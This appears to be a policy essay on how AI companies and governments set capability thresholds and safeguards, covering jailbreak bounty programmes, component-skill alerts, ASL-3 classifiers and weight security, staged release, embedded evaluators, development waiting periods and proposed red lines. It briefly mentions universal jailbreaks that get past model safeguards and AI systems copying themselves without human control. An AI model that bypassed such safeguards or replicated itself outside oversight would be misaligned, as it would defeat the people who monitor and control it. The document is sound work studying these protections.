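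A company can't match the number of people who will try its model, but it can hire some of them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a programme that pays outside researchers for *universal jailbreaks*, prompting methods that reliably get past a model's safeguards. A company could offer similar rewards for the highest score on a test of dangerous ability. It would have to vet participants, because it would be paying them to learn how to bring out that ability.

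Strong elicitation can make amateurs seem more dangerous than they are. It also covers only known methods, so a company still needs a buffer for methods invented later.

### Thresholds on component skills

If a harmful task requires several skills, a company can test for each one and warn others before a model has them all. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), Matteo Pistillo of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls these skills *precursory capabilities* and proposes that standards bodies such as ISO or the American NIST agree on a list of them for every company's framework to use. The Frontier Model Forum could prepare a first version. At set points in development, companies would also write *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and would adjust their safeguards and policies according to how convincing those arguments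 were.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, use a model of cyberattacks that shows why this can help. An attack has *K* phases, and each *p* is the chance of completing a phase if all the earlier ones have succeeded:

$$P_{\text{success}} = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_K$$

Suppose a model completes each of the first three phases of an attack 90% of the time and the fourth 10% of the time. The whole attack succeeds in 7% of attempts. If the next model improves only on the fourth phase, to 60%, the success rate jumps to 44%. This would surprise a company that tests only complete attacks. A company that tests each phase would already know that the earlier model had three of the four skills, and it could set an alert for when success rates on all phases but one are above 80%.

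Attackers may also have alternative routes. If a model can get into a network by deceptive email 30% of the time and through a software flaw 40% of the time, and the two are independent, it gets in by at least one route 58% of the time:

$$1 - (1 - 0.3)(1 - 0.4) = 0.58$$

A company that tracks only one route would underestimate the model.

Component thresholds would probably have given good warning of Mythos Preview's hacking ability. Claude Opus 4.6 already completed half the steps of the British network simulation, and earlier models were good at finding flaws. On ARC-AGI-3, the replays from May showed that models could work out what individual keys did.

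The approach fails when a system reaches the goal without the expected skill. AlphaFold 2 succeeded without the progress in simulating physical forces that CASP's organisers had expected to be necessary, so an alert tied to that progress would not have gone off.

Component skills also tend to be useful and common. Software maintainers, for example, want a model that finds flaws, so an alert triggered by that skill alone would flag many models that are mainly helpful.

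### Safeguards unless the danger can be ruled out

A red line is usually taken to mean that safeguards apply once tests show a model has crossed it. A developer can instead apply safeguards until it shows that the model is safely below the line. Anthropic did this when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

At the time, Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). All of the company's earlier models had run under ASL-2, the baseline. The policy required ASL-3 once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said ASL-3 was also required if the company had not yet established that a model was far enough below that threshold.

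Anthropic had judged the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to be far enough below the capability threshold that it didn't need ASL-3 protections. But that model had improved on some tasks related to biological weapons, so the company decided to prepare the protections for its next top model, Claude Opus 4, even if they proved unnecessary. Opus 4 then did clearly better on some of the tasks, and some outside testers reported that it was qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could not tell whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. It activated ASL-3 anyway, and said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. It ruled out the need for the next level, ASL-4.

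The ASL-3 safeguards had two purposes:

- **Preventing misuse.** Separate language models, called classifiers, check what users write and what Claude answers, and block a narrow range of harmful information. At first they covered only biological weapons.
- **Preventing theft of the model's weights.** Anthropic used more than 100 security controls. One requires two people to authorise access, and another limits how fast data can leave the company's secure systems. At ten megabytes a second, for example, a thief would need more than a day to copy a terabyte of weights, which gives security staff time to notice.

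This rule handles inconclusive tests well. It would have required safeguards for Mythos Preview if it had been applied strictly to automated AI research in April 2026, because Anthropic's tests could no longer rule out that the model was capable of it. Anthropic instead relied mainly on judgement to conclude that the model was below the threshold.

The rule helps much less when a test result is clear but wrong. A company whose model scored 6.9% on MATH or 13.3% on ARC-AGI-3's public games would have felt entitled to say it had ruled the ability out. The burden of proof therefore protects people only if elicitation is good.

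The safeguards also have drawbacks. The classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, though vetted organisations can get exemptions, and they use some extra computation, which Anthropic calls moderate. The approach also becomes less informative as models improve, because developers can rule out fewer abilities. Eventually every leading model would need the safeguards all the time. That may be the right result, but the threshold would then no longer distinguish between them.

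### Early safeguards and staged release

Anthropic activated ASL-3 early partly because it expected to find faults in the new safeguards and wanted to fix them before the safeguards were essential. Its reward programme and other tests had already found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, which Anthropic then addressed.

A company that builds safeguards early needs a smaller buffer, because it no longer has to allow for the 7 points or so that a model's ability would rise during six months of building them. But it may spend money and staff time on protection that turns out to be unnecessary or is designed for a different danger from the one that arrives. Anthropic's first classifiers, for example, did not protect against hacking.

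A company can also release a model in stages, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations before offering a model of similar ability to the public with safeguards. Anterola and colleagues express the benefit with a simple multiplier. Let *H* be the extra harm expected each year if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, and *s* the exposure under some other form of release. Then

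$$H_{\text{release}} = s \times H$$

If *H* is $2 billion and restricting access to trusted customers cuts exposure to a tenth, the expected harm is $200 million. If the company publishes the weights, *s* can be above 1, because users can remove the safeguards and modify the model. If *s* were 3, the expected harm would be $6 billion. These numbers are invented, and Anterola and colleagues call their own multipliers illustrative guesses.

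The greatest advantage of a staged release is that the first tests don't have to be right. If OpenAI had first given Sol to a few hundred skilled outsiders for a month, those users could have found the 95% harness before the public had the model. A staged release works only if the early users are free to push the model hard, and it doesn't address theft or risks from the company's own use. Anthropic's staff, for example, used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the announcement.

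### Several floors instead of one line

With a single red line, missing a crossing is very serious, because one jump can take a model from needing no special safeguards to needing all of them. A company can instead set several levels, with stronger safeguards at each. OpenAI's High and Critical levels work this way, as do Google DeepMind's lower tracked levels. If the levels are more than 9.5 points apart, even three months of ordinary growth plus a 6-point jump would take a model past at most one of them.

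Another problem is that companies set their levels differently. Anterola and colleagues compared three companies' rules on hacking. OpenAI's lower level and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly similar harm, but OpenAI's depends on what a model can do and Google DeepMind's on how much harm it is likely to add. The same model could therefore cross one and not the other. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at Google DeepMind. Anthropic's policy has no hacking threshold at all, though an earlier version listed hacking as a danger whose exact threshold was still unclear.

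Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum, or *floor*, with a shared way of measuring it. Any company could set stricter rules, but none could claim to meet the floor with a private test that outsiders can't check. For hacking and biological weapons, they would base the floor on expected harm:

$$\text{expected harm} = \text{attempts} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{harm per success}$$

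For example, suppose criminals make 1,000 attacks each year, 2% succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected harm is $20 million a year. If a model raises the number of attacks to 1,500 and the success rate to 4%, the expected harm rises to $60 million, so the model adds $40 million. Regulators could require stronger safeguards as that added harm grows.

The data are too poor for a precise floor. By one estimate, cybercrime costs about $500 billion a year worldwide, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. That figure includes spending on defence but leaves out harder-to-measure costs such as stolen intellectual property. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence to set any number. Their floor for automated AI research uses a break in the trend of AI progress, which no one can confirm until progress has already sped up.

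Common floors would have mattered most for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic would have been held to a hacking threshold. They would not have helped anyone predict any of the six jumps.

### Outside evaluators and a waiting period

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside every leading AI company. They would have access similar to an employee's, so they could report incidents, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished models. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies.

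Such evaluators could have seen the training data, new methods and internal results behind most of the jumps, none of which appear in public scores. They could also have told the public about Mythos Preview during its six weeks of internal use. Their usefulness depends on what they are allowed to publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in October 2026 left out most of the evidence METR found most informative because Anthropic redacted it.

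In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and outlined a law. Companies would have to assess the risks when they start to train a leading model or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the government could block internal training as well as public releases if it followed a defined procedure.

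The law would also slow the feedback loop in which each model helps build the next. A company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve future leading models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

Suppose a company takes 120 days to build each new model. A 90-day wait would keep the newest model out of three quarters of that work, a 60-day wait out of half, and a 14-day wait out of about an eighth. Older models could still help throughout.

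A waiting period would have done little about most of the jumps covered here, because they came from new human ideas. It is meant for jumps caused by AI systems getting better at AI research, a danger that may only now be arriving. It would also give outsiders more time to test a model. They took up to three weeks to find out what Sol could do on ARC-AGI-3, so 60 days would probably be long enough for a similar discovery, but 14 days might not be.

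Anthropic itself has adopted only the 14-day version, as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to commercial pressure and reports that Amodei may lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

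The mathematician Olle Häggström considers this far too little. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, assumes that six more generations of models separate today's AI from one that nobody can stop. Six waits of 14 days would gain only 84 days. Six waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months, close to the "year or two" that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. Both figures assume that all other progress stops during the waits, so the real gain would be smaller. Häggström thinks Anthropic should stop building such systems whatever its competitors do.

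### Red lines set by governments

All of these measures require someone to judge how capable a model is. Governments could instead ban certain behaviours or uses regardless of test results. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a declaration published in September 2025, urged them to agree on such limits, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 200 prominent people signed it, including ten Nobel laureates.

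The declaration does not set specific red lines. The article *Global call for AI red lines* lists possible ones. Some would ban uses of AI, such as in nuclear warfare and mass surveillance, and others would ban behaviours, such as systems copying themselves without human control.

Jumps in ability affect bans on uses the least. A ban on letting AI make decisions about nuclear weapons applies no matter when a model became good at making them. Bans on behaviours still need tests, for example to check that a model never helps to design a biological weapon. A ban on an ability, such as hacking well-defended systems, would have the same problem as the companies' red lines, because a developer might learn that a model had the ability only after training it.

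By late 2026, governments had made little visible progress towards an agreement. In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). The same month, President Trump rejected any global scheme for controlling AI in a speech to the UN General Assembly (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked member states to take no more than a year to develop a framework for managing AI risks, a timetable that runs almost a year past the Call's deadline (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

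National laws are more likely in the short term. Amodei wants any US federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed, and he wants companies that comply to remain open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Liability would give companies a reason to act on dangers that no written threshold covers, though it applies only after the damage is done and is little use if the damage is catastrophic.

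### Would the alarms go off too often?

Staff may stop taking alerts seriously if most are false alarms, as 59% of the wide buffer's alerts were in the example above. Using several proposals together would add to the false alarms, because component skills, changed settings and wider buffers would each set off alerts.

The best way to handle false alarms is to keep the first response small. A company could run two weeks of closer testing after one alert, limit access after a second, and stop training only on strong evidence. Fire departments accept many false alarms because an unnecessary visit does little harm compared with a fire. This approach works less well for measures that affect customers directly, such as classifiers that block a biologist's legitimate questions. For those measures, companies have to keep reducing errors and exempting users they have vetted.

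### The cost of delay

Slowing AI down also delays its benefits. Amodei, who proposes a slowdown, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Delay is also expensive for the companies. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial".

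Better testing takes much less time than a pause, and a staged release can get benefits sooner to the people who need them most. Partners in Project Glasswing were using Mythos Preview to repair software when a full public release would have been hard to justify. Even the proposed slowdown may be milder than it sounds. Dean Ball, who signed an open letter about pacing AI, has in mind a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *The Pacing of the Frontier*).

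If Ball is right, the delay to cures is modest, but so is the extra protection. If the rate were well above today's, the buffers would need to be wider than the ones calculated here.

### Rivals who don't follow

A company that waits may fall behind one that doesn't. Amodei accepts much of this argument, and he wants a law because a single company that ignores the rules is enough to endanger the public. To deal with foreign competitors, he would combine domestic rules with export controls on chips and better protection against theft, so that American companies could slow down without falling behind.

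Critics doubt that he is the right person to set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. That is a good reason to let governments or independent bodies write the rules, but it doesn't show that the rules would be bad.

Verification is the harder problem. Anthropic has suggested a global mechanism loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but Scientific American reports that the company says laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed down. Algorithmic improvements give inspectors much less to see than missiles do.

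Forethought's *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* explains why this could get worse. While progress depends on buying more chips, there are natural delays, and a company can be fairly sure that no rival is suddenly racing ahead. If AI systems speed up research without many more chips, companies lose that reassurance and may rush for fear that others are rushing. Embedded evaluators could restore some of it by confirming how fast each company is moving, at least in countries that allow them.

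A company can adopt many of the proposals whatever its rivals do. It can widen its buffer, test with better harnesses and track component skills without slowing down much, and it learns more about its own product by doing so. Rivals matter mainly when a test result is alarming and someone has to decide whether to stop.

### Thresholds too vague to enforce

Pistillo lists vagueness as one of the main criticisms of the companies' policies. For example, OpenAI's early framework used the phrase "meaningfully improved assistance" for help with weapons, and observers could reasonably disagree about when a model provides it. A useful standard from British government advice is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a model has reached a threshold.

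Common tests and numerical floors would help, but a precise number can still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic's slope-ratio test had an exact threshold of 2, yet its result ranged from 1.86 to about 4.3 depending on where the line was split. FrontierMath gave exact scores even though many of its problems were faulty. A threshold therefore needs a stated margin of error and an agreed rule for results that fall within it. The ASL-3 approach has such a rule, which is to add protection when in doubt.

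### Is progress smooth enough already?

Some people think large jumps in dangerous ability are too unlikely to justify these measures. The best evidence for their view is the general index, on which even surprising models have been only months ahead of the trend. There may also be physical limits on how fast AI can improve. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss the idea that products such as self-driving cars improve only as fast as real-world use exposes their failures, which takes time and willing users.

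That limit applies much less to the abilities in these cases. A program can play millions of games of Go against itself, and a model can practise hacking on simulated networks, without waiting for anyone. Biological weapons are a better example of a danger that the need for real-world experiments might slow down.

One ability can also jump while the average rises smoothly, as GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 showed. The companies publish no figures for their current margins, so outsiders can't confirm that they are wide enough even for smooth progress. If the pace has doubled, as METR's central estimate for Anthropic suggests, three months of ordinary growth would use 7 points of a 10-point buffer and leave 3 for a jump.
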